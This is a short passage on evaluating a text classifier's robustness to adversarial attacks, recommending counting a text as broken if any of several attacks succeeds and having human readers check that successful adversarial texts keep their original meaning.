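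The tester should run several attacks and count the classifier as failing on a text if any of them succeeds, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Separate averages for each attack don't show which texts only one attack can break. Human readers then need to check whether the successful texts keep their original meaning, because an attacker who has to avoid a whole group of synonyms will often use words with a different meaning.
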